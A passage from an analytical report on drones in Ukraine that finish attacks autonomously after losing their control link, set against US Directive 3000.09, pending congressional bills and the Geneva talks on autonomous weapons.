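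After that moment, the operator doesn't know whether the red square is still on the right vehicle, who has come near it, or, unless another drone is watching, whether the attack succeeded. The operator may not even know whether the drone is attacking. РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026), a report by a Ukrainian news agency, explains that operators discover jamming when the connection suddenly weakens. A drone without a target lock then begins its fallback or falls. If the operator switches on the lock just as the picture breaks up, the command may not reach the drone, and the screen would look the same whether the drone was diving at a vehicle or hovering over a field.

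### How the handover can fail

The simplest failure is that the pilot marks the wrong object and the software follows it. Many FPV drones use analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution. Marking the target from further away lets the drone cope with an earlier loss of contact, but the pilot sees less detail. CSIS reports that the range of target recognition has increased from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. A truck at 1 kilometre takes up about an eleventh of the screen area that it would at 300 metres. Enlarging the picture makes the truck look bigger but doesn't necessarily add detail.

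Tracking software can also switch from the marked object to another one. In each new frame, it searches for the best match to what it was tracking in the previous frame. If two similar trucks pass each other, or the target disappears behind a tree, the best match may be the wrong truck or a patch of background. A pilot with a working video link might notice the square jump to the wrong place and correct it.

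Some systems shift the mark by design. Mex told Reuters that his drone's software had a memory of cars, motorcycles and other vehicles. If he placed a mark two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, he said, the software "will already adjust to it". He presumably meant that the drone, not the mark, was that far from the car. This adjustment makes a rough mark usable, which helps when the connection is unstable. But if a military truck and a civilian van stand side by side, the software may determine which vehicle the pilot's mark refers to. Whether such a mark counts as human selection of the target is also a legal question.

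Decoys such as inflatable tanks and dummy guns are common on both sides. CSIS writes that AI counters decoys that deceive the human eye, but also that decoys confound recognition algorithms and operators alike. Both are possible, because software that has learned to detect last month's decoys may fail on new ones, and CSIS notes that developers have to keep retraining it. An attack on an inflatable tank mostly wastes a drone. Mistaking a civilian object for a military one is more serious, and better image recognition only partly prevents it. The Ukrainian system ZIR can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but identifying a minivan does not establish who is inside.

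Finally, the mark may be correct when the pilot makes it and wrong a few seconds later. An ambulance may stop beside a damaged vehicle, or soldiers may climb out and surrender. The tracker would not react to either, because the vehicle still looks the same. With a live picture, the pilot could steer away.

Terminal guidance also gives Ukraine many more pilots by shortening training. CSIS says people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual FPV flying takes long practice. But a pilot who relies on the target lock from the start may have little manual skill when it fails, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

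### How much the guidance improves hit rates

Published figures come almost entirely from people who fly, buy or sell the drones:

| Who gave the figure | What it describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front-line operators | FPV missions that succeed | 10–15%; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots |
| Military and industry interviewees | Strikes that succeed without and with autonomous navigation | 10–20% without; 70–80% with |
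| The Fourth Law, a maker of guidance modules | Improvement from its own module | 2–3 times in one statement, 2–4 times in another |
| Drone commander in the Azov brigade | Drones that reach the target by radio and by cable | As low as 30% by radio; 50% or more by cable |

The first two rows come from CSIS. The company's claims appeared in dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases* (2025) and Mezha's *Two Ukrainian companies have begun mass production of autonomous drones*. The Azov commander, call sign Yas, spoke to TWZ for *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* in May 2025.

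CSIS puts the gain from autonomous navigation at three to four times, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5 times (20 to 70 per cent) to 8 times (10 to 80 per cent). For highly skilled pilots, going from 30–50 per cent to 70–80 per cent would be a gain of 1.4 to 2.7 times. The software therefore seems to help average pilots most, which fits with the shorter training.

CSIS also reports that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the hit rates. If each drone succeeds with probability p, one success takes an average of 1/p drones, or about eight at 12 per cent and between one and two at 75 per cent. But the same interviewees may well have supplied both figures, so one does not independently confirm the other.

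The success rate of 70 to 80 per cent may not mean that this share of launched drones hit what their pilots wanted. A drone counts as successful if it lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so hitting any part of a tank counts even if the tank survives. The figure may also leave out drones that never got close enough for the pilot to mark a target. If, for example, half of all drones are lost on the way and 75 per cent of the rest succeed, the success rate per launch is 37.5 per cent.

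Yas's figures make the second explanation more likely. Radio jamming cannot affect a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, yet he put such a drone's chance of success at about 50 per cent, describing this at one point as the chance of striking the target and at another as the chance of reaching it. It would be surprising if radio drones with terminal guidance did so much better per launch than drones with an unjammable connection, unless the software steers far better than a human operator in the last few seconds.

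None of these figures measures how many drones jamming brings down. Yas estimates that radio drones fail up to 70 times in 100 and cable drones about 50, so switching to cable would reduce failures by at most about 20 per 100 flights. Jamming accounts for only some of that difference, since he also blamed crowded frequencies. But cables also cause failures, so radio problems could cause more than 20 failures per 100 flights. The operators' low success rates also reflect bad weather, moving targets and mistakes. Terminal guidance very probably improves hit rates a lot, but the exact multiple depends mostly on which flights are counted.

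### What pilots still do in 2026

Terminal guidance was rare until recently. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, reported that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on "middle-strike" drones, which are mostly fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front.

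People still steer most of these drones to the target area. The Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported in June that pilots flew the drones manually and neural networks handled the last part (Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*). Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, describes a heavy strike drone called the Zozulia. A crew launches it from a field in southern Ukraine, but its operator may be in a control room anywhere in the country, connected by satellite internet.

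Zhluktenko said in August that a large share of Ukraine's drones now had a target lock and could finish an attack after losing video or commands, but he insisted that operators still chose the targets. That last claim is hard to check for some models. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the Hornet can apparently fly itself over occupied territory and is said to identify targets automatically. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, would not comment on how the drone is piloted. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have said that the Bumblebee, another of the company's drones, can work with or without a pilot.

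Autonomy also lets one operator supervise more drones at once, Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics told Business Insider. An operator watching several attacks might miss the last chance to abort one of them, even with a perfect link, much as Waymo's remote staff could not respond to every car.

### The Molniya drones without antennas

On 1 July 2026, *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (BlackSeaNews, 2026) reported that a Russian Molniya, a cheap strike drone resembling a model aeroplane, had hit a target in Ukraine without carrying a control antenna. The source was a Ukrainian radio expert known as "Flash", who published a photograph. Two days later, according to *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026), he said Russia was using an autonomous version in large numbers at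 Zaporizhzhia.

On 6 July a Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, cites Ukrainian experts and officers who examined the wreckage. They said that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that, near the station, software was supposed to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise.

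The evidence for this is fairly good, but almost all of it comes from one side. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises it. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. A missing antenna alone would prove little, since a drone can also fly to stored coordinates. The stronger evidence comes from the computer, which was unencrypted. Investigators said they had found terrain pictures for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The reporters did not publish pictures of the wreckage from the fatal attack, so the account of that drone rests on Ukrainian officials and experts.

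CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Other accounts went further than the evidence. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relayed the view that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", although people had chosen the petrol station. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the drone "independently selected and struck" the station. The drone did not select the station or hit it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the target.

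This handover differed from the one Mex described, in which he had a link and lost it. The Molniya's crew gave up control at launch and could not take it back, so their last chance to abort came before the drone took off. With a live link, a pilot might have seen the building or the people in front of it, so the autonomy may explain why these three people died. But a person had chosen to attack a civilian site, a petrol station in a city, and if the navigation had worked, the drone might have blown up the propane tanks instead.

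Ukraine has experimented with similar systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said its forces were testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a manufacturer's account, which Kyiv has not confirmed, of a single test two years earlier. According to the manufacturer, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers.

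### Keeping the operator connected by cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. The pilot can see the target and steer away until impact. A handover is unnecessary unless the cable breaks.

Russia started using these drones in spring 2024. Sutea (2026) reports in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that they first appeared in large numbers that August, around Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region. In May 2025 they made up less than 5 per cent of the drones in Yas's battalion of Ukraine's National Guard. A Guard brigade later told NV's *Ukraine’s drone mastery overwhelms Russia’s numerical superiority* that the drones flew about half of the missions that ordinary FPV drones would otherwise have flown. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20%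 to 70%* that by September 2026 they made up 70 per cent of all drones the Guard used, up from about a fifth.

Procurement has also grown beyond the Guard, which is only one part of Ukraine's forces. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) cites defence ministry figures showing that 374,000 fibre-optic drones were delivered under its procurement agency's contracts in 2025. By April 2026, more than 92 per cent of that number had been delivered again, or at least 344,000 in about four months. One Ukrainian drone operator estimated on a national broadcast in May that 90 per cent of the Russian drones attacking the combat area in Kharkiv region were on cables (Gwara Media (2026)).

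This growth is hard to reconcile with Axe's view that AI guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem. If it had, units would have less reason to accept the considerable drawbacks of a cable.

The most obvious limit of cable drones is range. Yas's unit had used them effectively at up to 15 kilometres and knew of successful flights at 20, while Russian ones reached 30. Gwara Media's source said Russian cables had since reached 50 kilometres. Alexey Babenko, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by TWZ, put the success rate of Ukraine's long-range spools at only 30 per cent at 15 kilometres, compared with 80 per cent for Russian flights of up to 20. Middle-strike drones can attack more than 200 kilometres behind the front, far beyond the reach of even a 50-kilometre cable, so they have to use radio or satellite links, fly a stored route, or do without an operator.

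The spool also adds weight, which tends to make a small drone slower and less agile and leaves less capacity for batteries or explosives. The cable can snag or tear, and TWZ shows a post about a Russian drone that cut a cable with its rotor blades. Yas called the technology "quite fragile" and said handling mistakes could cause loss of control or even an accidental explosion. Video from a radio-controlled drone often deteriorates before it cuts out, but a cable may snap without warning, so a cable drone still needs a safe fallback.

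Supply was also a problem. In 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about $1,200, and good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months. In January 2026, an officer in the Khartiia brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state deliveries met at most about a third of his unit's demand (*Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026).

Cable and terminal guidance are therefore not full substitutes for each other. Within its reach, a cable preserves the operator's ability to abort, which no guidance software can do after the link is lost. That reach is short, and many people are also likely to be moving around targets within it.

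### Why so few misdirected attacks are on record

Public reporting contains almost no confirmed cases in which a pilot marked one object and terminal guidance struck another, but this is weak evidence of how often it happens. If drones finished 100,000 attacks on terminal guidance in a year and one in 1,000 hit the wrong object, there would be 100 such cases. They would be scattered along a front where explosions are constant, and hardly anyone would be able to recognise them.

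As with the Predators that vanished, the ground record ends when the link is lost. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, an August article in Small Wars Journal, points out that drones with little or no data connection may leave no operator logs or video for investigators to review. Without these records, it is very hard to check whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. The explosion usually destroys whatever the drone itself stored. An investigator who finds a burnt-out civilian car and some drone fragments cannot tell whether the pilot mistook the car for a military vehicle, the tracker drifted off the intended target, or the pilot meant to hit the car.

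Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia attack were unusually lucky. Some Molniyas from the same campaign failed to explode, and the computer that investigators examined was not encrypted. CSIS recommends encryption to stop an enemy from copying guidance software, and Ukrainian companies already use it. That makes military sense, but outsiders who recover an encrypted drone may learn very little about why it hit what it did.

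Those who do have records have reasons to focus on successes. Manufacturers advertise hit rates, and units publish compilations of strikes. Ukraine also awards units points they can exchange for drones and other equipment when they verifiably destroy Russian targets. This gives them a strong incentive to film their hits, but no comparable reward for finding out where a missing drone went. A second drone watching from above can show the result of an attack after the first one loses contact, and a cable drone normally transmits until it explodes. Both could provide evidence of mistakes, but the military decides which recordings anyone else sees.

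## US and United Nations rules for weapons that lose contact

Drones that finish an attack on their own were used in Ukraine before states had agreed on any international rule for what a weapon may do once it loses contact. The United States has had a written policy since 2012. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official later in charge of revising it, called it "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems", according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

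Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds only the US Defense Department. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons that do part of their work without an operator. The 2012 version contained an explicit rule for lost links, but the 2023 version that replaced it does not.

### The deleted sentence

Both versions divide weapons into two classes. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

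The 2012 rule covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. These had to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, including through jamming, they would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone could therefore still finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen before the link failed.

The rule appeared in a list of systems that could go through the ordinary approval process, and it did not apply to autonomous weapons. A weapon outside the list needed the consent of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. So the Pentagon could have built a drone that hunted for targets while out of contact, if those officials had agreed. Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop, before the 2023 revision, that no part of the department had yet triggered that review.

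The 2023 version keeps part of the rule's effect by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone that switches to finding its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs senior approval.

The two versions differ more in how they treat unintended behaviour. Suppose a drone's tracking software tends to jump from the marked truck to a similar one nearby. Under the 2012 sentence, a reviewer could argue that the drone did not meet the design requirement, because after losing its link it might attack a truck that nobody had selected. Under the 2023 version, the drone is still semi-autonomous because its designers intended it to follow the marked truck. The jump is a failure, and the designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable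 levels" while still meeting mission objectives, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides what is acceptable.

Officials do not appear to have publicly explained the deletion. When the Department of Defense announced the new version, it cited changes in the department and the world, and a requirement to reissue directives within certain periods. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) also cited advances in technology and stated that the directive's core "remains unchanged". Horowitz had earlier pointed out that the 2012 text was older than the Pentagon's joint AI centre and AI ethics principles. None of these statements mentions lost communications.

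### Limits on time and area

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles must not attack newly selected targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an attack | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Weapon cannot keep within the limits | Stop, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
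| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons behave as intended | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Operator's display | Understandable, with feedback on the system's status | Also shows, for example, which actions are the operator's and which the system's |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" may be only a matter of drafting, but it matters for a weapon that has lost its link. A drone with a dead link can still seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but it cannot obtain any, so under the 2023 wording it has to stop.

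However, the weapon has to stop only if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended. A drone whose link is jammed may carry on if it can still meet those constraints.

The directive also leaves open what stopping involves. A missile might destroy itself, whereas a drone has several possible fallbacks.

Area limits can also fail under spoofing, because a drone may be far outside its permitted area while its navigation shows a position inside it. Time limits are more robust, since an onboard clock keeps running without a radio signal. A drone flying at 25 metres a second with a 60-second limit can travel at most 1.5 kilometres through the air, whatever its navigation receiver reports. But a time limit does little to confine a long-range drone, since four hours of flight at 50 metres a second covers 720 kilometres.

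The 2023 version lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The 2012 version had the same list, so the list was not added to replace the deleted sentence.

The current directive probably does most for weapons that lose contact through its testing requirements. Systems must undergo realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. After a software change, testers must look for new operating states, and a change in how the system moves between states, such as from operator control to terminal guidance, may require retesting the whole weapon. These requirements depend heavily on DOT&E, which decides when many of the additional tests are needed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

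### Terminal guidance and wire-guided weapons

A drone that steers itself onto a marked target is semi-autonomous under both versions. The definition includes terminal guidance "to home in on selected targets", as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. It does not require that the operator be able to change that decision afterwards. A drone with a target lock is therefore still semi-autonomous if its link fails a kilometre from the target.

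The definition also covers "fire and forget" missiles, including those that find their target only after launch. These rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only targets an operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. By this standard, a rough mark like the Ukrainian pilot Mex's probably counts as human selection if the pilot has seen one truck on an empty road, but not if the software has to choose between two vehicles side by side.

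The 2023 version of the directive added a definition of "specific target group" that includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. An operator who selects only a kind of object, for example by sending a drone to destroy any tank it recognises, has not selected a target in the directive's sense, so the drone is autonomous.

By this test, the Russian Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would probably count as autonomous if investigators are right that its software was meant to recognize propane tanks by type. But the definition sets no limit on the size of a selected target, so someone could object that people had already selected the petrol station and the software was only choosing where to hit it. A petrol station is a single site, but applying the same reasoning to an industrial district would make almost any weapon semi-autonomous.

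A weapon's classification determines how much scrutiny it gets. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, senior officials must verify, among other things, that its design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. Drones that only home in on marked targets are exempt from that review, although they still need testing and a legal review. This exemption made more sense for missiles with a few seconds left to fly than for a drone that may fly for half a minute or more without contact.

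Both versions exclude munitions that the operator guides manually, and name laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as examples. The exclusion seems to cover a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies to impact, although neither version mentions such drones. The exclusion is reasonable because the operator steers throughout and can turn the weapon away. But some designers may add a target lock in case the cable snaps. The directive ought to apply to such a drone, because it would no longer be purely manually guided.

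Some critics want to change the definitions themselves. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would cover decisions made before the pilot marks a target, which a rule about terminal guidance leaves out.

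### A new version due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. As of early December no new version appeared to have been published, so the 2023 directive remained the latest public text, and nobody outside the government could tell whether the update deals with lost communications.

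The memorandum does not mention them. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a strict reading, this is impossible for a drone whose link has failed. The memorandum also requires AI to be "robust", meaning that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including conditions it was not intended for. A drone that keeps operating under jamming is more robust in this sense but less controllable. The memorandum gives no guidance on which requirement should prevail, and the new directive could favor either.

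Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him as crediting the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons "are geographically delimited in use, allow for termination" and withstand manipulation by an enemy. Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent attacks on friendly forces and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He wanted answers by 26 June.

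In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This does not match the directive's text, which defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and attack targets without further human intervention and sets out how to get one approved. The "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires may come from the commander who decides where, when and against what to use the weapon.

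Horowitz was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The military has some reason to want them, because attacking the wrong vehicle also wastes the drone. But reliably hitting the marked object does not prevent a mistaken attack if the mark was wrong or the situation has changed. Horowitz still thought Congress could usefully write into law the human role in decisions about force.

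### Proposals in Congress

The closest provision to the deleted sentence is the "degraded communications safeguard" in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the Senate on 8 June. When communications fail, it would bar autonomous as well as semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not previously selected. Since the safeguard would be law, the Pentagon could not drop it in a later revision.

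Schiff's wording may have a loophole. It adds "general classes or specific types of targets" to the things a weapon may not attack unless an operator has selected them. This may imply that an operator can select a whole class in advance, even though the addition appears to tighten the rule. A drone told to attack tanks could then attack any tank after losing its link. On a stricter reading, an operator must still select each tank beforehand. The bill would be clearer without the added phrase.

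The bill would also require weapons that use AI to choose or attack targets to work within a designated time, area and set of targets. A weapon that could not complete an attack within those limits would have to stop until its operator and commander had evaluated the situation. The operator would have to receive feedback in real time or close to it, with no exception for a failed link. If this requirement is read literally, no drone could comply while jammed, even though the bill includes a safeguard written specifically for that condition.

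The HALO Act would also require records of target data, decision logic and operator actions detailed enough for a review after each attack. Such records are often missing for Ukrainian strike drones. A designer could meet part of the requirement by having the weapon send the ground station a record when the operator marks the target, but that record would not cover the flight after the link failed.

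Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced six days earlier, would require a senior official to approve each "high-consequence" use of AI after checking that it had fallback procedures for degradation or failure. The bill does not specify what the fallback should be, and it also calls for "mission-continuity measures", so continuing the attack might qualify. Autonomous weapons are automatically high-consequence, but a drone that homes in on a marked target is semi-autonomous under the bill's definitions. It would be covered only if it fell into another high-consequence category, such as AI used to support lethal targeting decisions.

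The proposal with the best prospects is in the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, and the U.S. Senate placed it on its calendar five days later as S. 4784. Liang reports that the text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. Weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators, with adequate monitoring data
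- a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- records of target selection.

An operator cannot use manual control once the link is lost, so it is a poor fail-safe for that situation. The manual-control requirement suits a drone whose software misbehaves while the radio still works. Liang's summary of the provisions does not include Schiff's safeguard or any other rule specifically for lost communications.

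Two other provisions relate to problems that recur in the accidents. The committee wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help to show how often handovers fail. It also wants the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills of the people who use it, the problem Bainbridge described.

The House committee's looser version, approved on 5 June, tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues as it does so. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals still left important gaps in protecting civilians. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put robust safeguards into the bill.

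### The Geneva negotiations

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group of the treaty's member states has discussed the subject since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and how long, where and at what scale it operates. The US directive of the same year sets similar limits on time and area. The group has since worked on a draft text for an international instrument.

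Rules on intervention and deactivation are harder to agree on, because both may require a working link. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for binding rules that include "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". A rule that operators must always be able to intervene would prohibit most radio-controlled drones that finish an attack after losing contact. If the rule applied only where intervention was feasible, a state could argue that jamming had made it infeasible. A requirement to build in self-deactivation would be easier to meet under jamming, because a timer or an onboard check can stop the weapon without an outside signal.

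At the convention's review conference in November 2026, states agreed on a mandate to develop an instrument by consensus. They left the instrument's legal status open, so it could become a binding protocol or something weaker, such as a political declaration.

That wording leaves room for positions that states have held for years. Austria, many other countries and the ICRC want a treaty. In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly asked states to conclude one by 2026. Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient, and the United States has generally preferred non-binding measures. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, 166 states were in favour, 15 abstained, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The General Assembly can pass a resolution with such a majority, but the Geneva talks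 work by consensus, so a single state can block a text there.

States also have to decide which weapons the instrument covers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. If the instrument covers only weapons that select their own targets, its provisions on intervention might not apply to a drone whose target a human marked.

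### A link that drops three seconds after the mark

Imagine a US drone flying at 25 metres a second towards a military truck. The pilot marks the truck from 1 kilometre away, and the software takes over the steering. Three seconds later, jamming cuts the link in both directions. The drone is then 925 metres from the truck and 37 seconds from impact.

Those three seconds were too short for the pilot to respond in time to anything that happened after placing the mark. With a 2-second delay around the control loop and 1 second to react, an abort command arrives 3 seconds after the event that prompted it. The attack runs for 40 seconds, during which nobody can revise the decision and a person could walk about 55 metres.

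| What happens next | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | HALO Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone follows the truck and hits it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Truck vanishes, and the drone attacks another that its software chose by design | Not allowed for a semi-autonomous weapon | Needs senior approval as an autonomous weapon | Not allowed, unless selecting a class of target is enough |
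| Tracker slips onto a civilian van | Arguably breaks the design rule | A failure that designers must make acceptably rare | Arguably breaks the design rule |
| Truck leaves the intended area | No area limit; the time limit still applies | Drone must stop | Drone must stop |
| Ambulance stops beside the truck | No specific duty to stop | No specific duty to stop | No specific duty to stop |

The deleted sentence makes no difference in the ordinary case, where the drone follows the right truck, because it barred new targets and the truck was selected before the link failed. Restoring it would help with the second and third cases, which are serious, but would not give the pilot a way to call off the attack.

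The limits on time and area help only if they are tight. If the commander allows five minutes and an area 5 kilometres across, the drone will almost certainly hit something before it reaches either limit. A limit of 20 seconds without contact would stop this attack 17 seconds before impact, with 425 metres still to fly. It would also stop many strikes on legitimate targets, because jamming is often worst near the target. The 2023 directive permits such a limit but does not require it.

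The ambulance is the hardest case. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, obliges attackers to call off or pause an attack once they can see that the target is a civilian one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot whose screen has gone dead can't see either of these things. Any effective precaution has to come before the pilot marks the truck, while there is still time to consider who might reach it in the next 40 seconds. The pilot can reasonably judge that on an empty track at night, but it may be impossible to know on a road through a town.

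If an international instrument covered the drone and required an operator to be able to intervene throughout, the same attack would break the rule as soon as the link dropped, even if the drone hit the right truck and harmed nobody else. If the instrument required only limits on time and area, the result would be much the same as under the 2023 directive.

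## Proposals for human control without a live link

A pilot who has lost the link cannot call off an attack, so human control over the weapon has to come from somewhere else. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) contrasts two views of where that control lies. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes want deliberate human judgement over each engagement, while Merel Ekelhof found control spread across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets. By Roff and Moyes's test, a pilot who marks a truck has judged that engagement, but a commander who sends a drone to search for trucks probably has not. On Ekelhof's account, the commander's planning is also part of human control.

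### A person who can intervene until impact

The most direct way to protect an ambulance that stops beside the target is to keep a person able to intervene, because the operator can see it and steer the weapon away. People can also recognise things that nobody programmed the software to recognise. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a soldier laying down a rifle, who may be surrendering, may look the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it.

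The ICRC also argues that the legal duty to cancel an unlawful attack lasts throughout the attack, so instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to choose it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter view that earlier human input cannot substitute for control during use. Militaries may therefore need weapons that operate slowly enough for a person to control.

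The main objection is that requiring live supervision would rule out many accurate weapons. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, calls a blanket requirement for it "neither realistic nor desirable". He gives the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own vehicle within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. He fears that commanders would use unguided weapons instead. In the Second World War, half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany missed by more than 3,300 feet.

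Supporters can reply that the rule need only cover weapons that fly long enough for a person to react. Even with a perfect link, an operator cannot react to events in the last few seconds, so nobody could apply "until impact" literally. Work's point about substitutes is harder to answer. A unit that is not allowed to finish an attack by drone might instead fire artillery shells, which cannot be recalled.

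A connected operator may also contribute very little. The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, cites reports that Israeli personnel approved targets recommended by an AI system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. Israel's military called the published figures baseless. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a less disputed example of people accepting a machine's recommendation too readily. But if the link works, even a hurried operator can stop an attack when an ambulance appears, so these cases are a reason to give operators more time and better information.

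The ICRC does not insist on a live link in every case. If a person cannot stop an autonomous weapon, the ICRC would require the weapon to have a reliable way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

### Limits set before launch

The ICRC wants strict limits on what the autonomous weapons it would still permit can attack, for how long, over what area and how many times. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when, so they must judge the lawfulness of every strike it might make. This is feasible only if there are few possible strikes. According to ICRC (2022), the limits on time, area and scale are meant to enable human judgement "in relation to a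 specific attack".

The type of target matters because some are much easier to confuse with civilian objects. A weapon that identifies one type of submarine by its sound is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks carrying soldiers could easily strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

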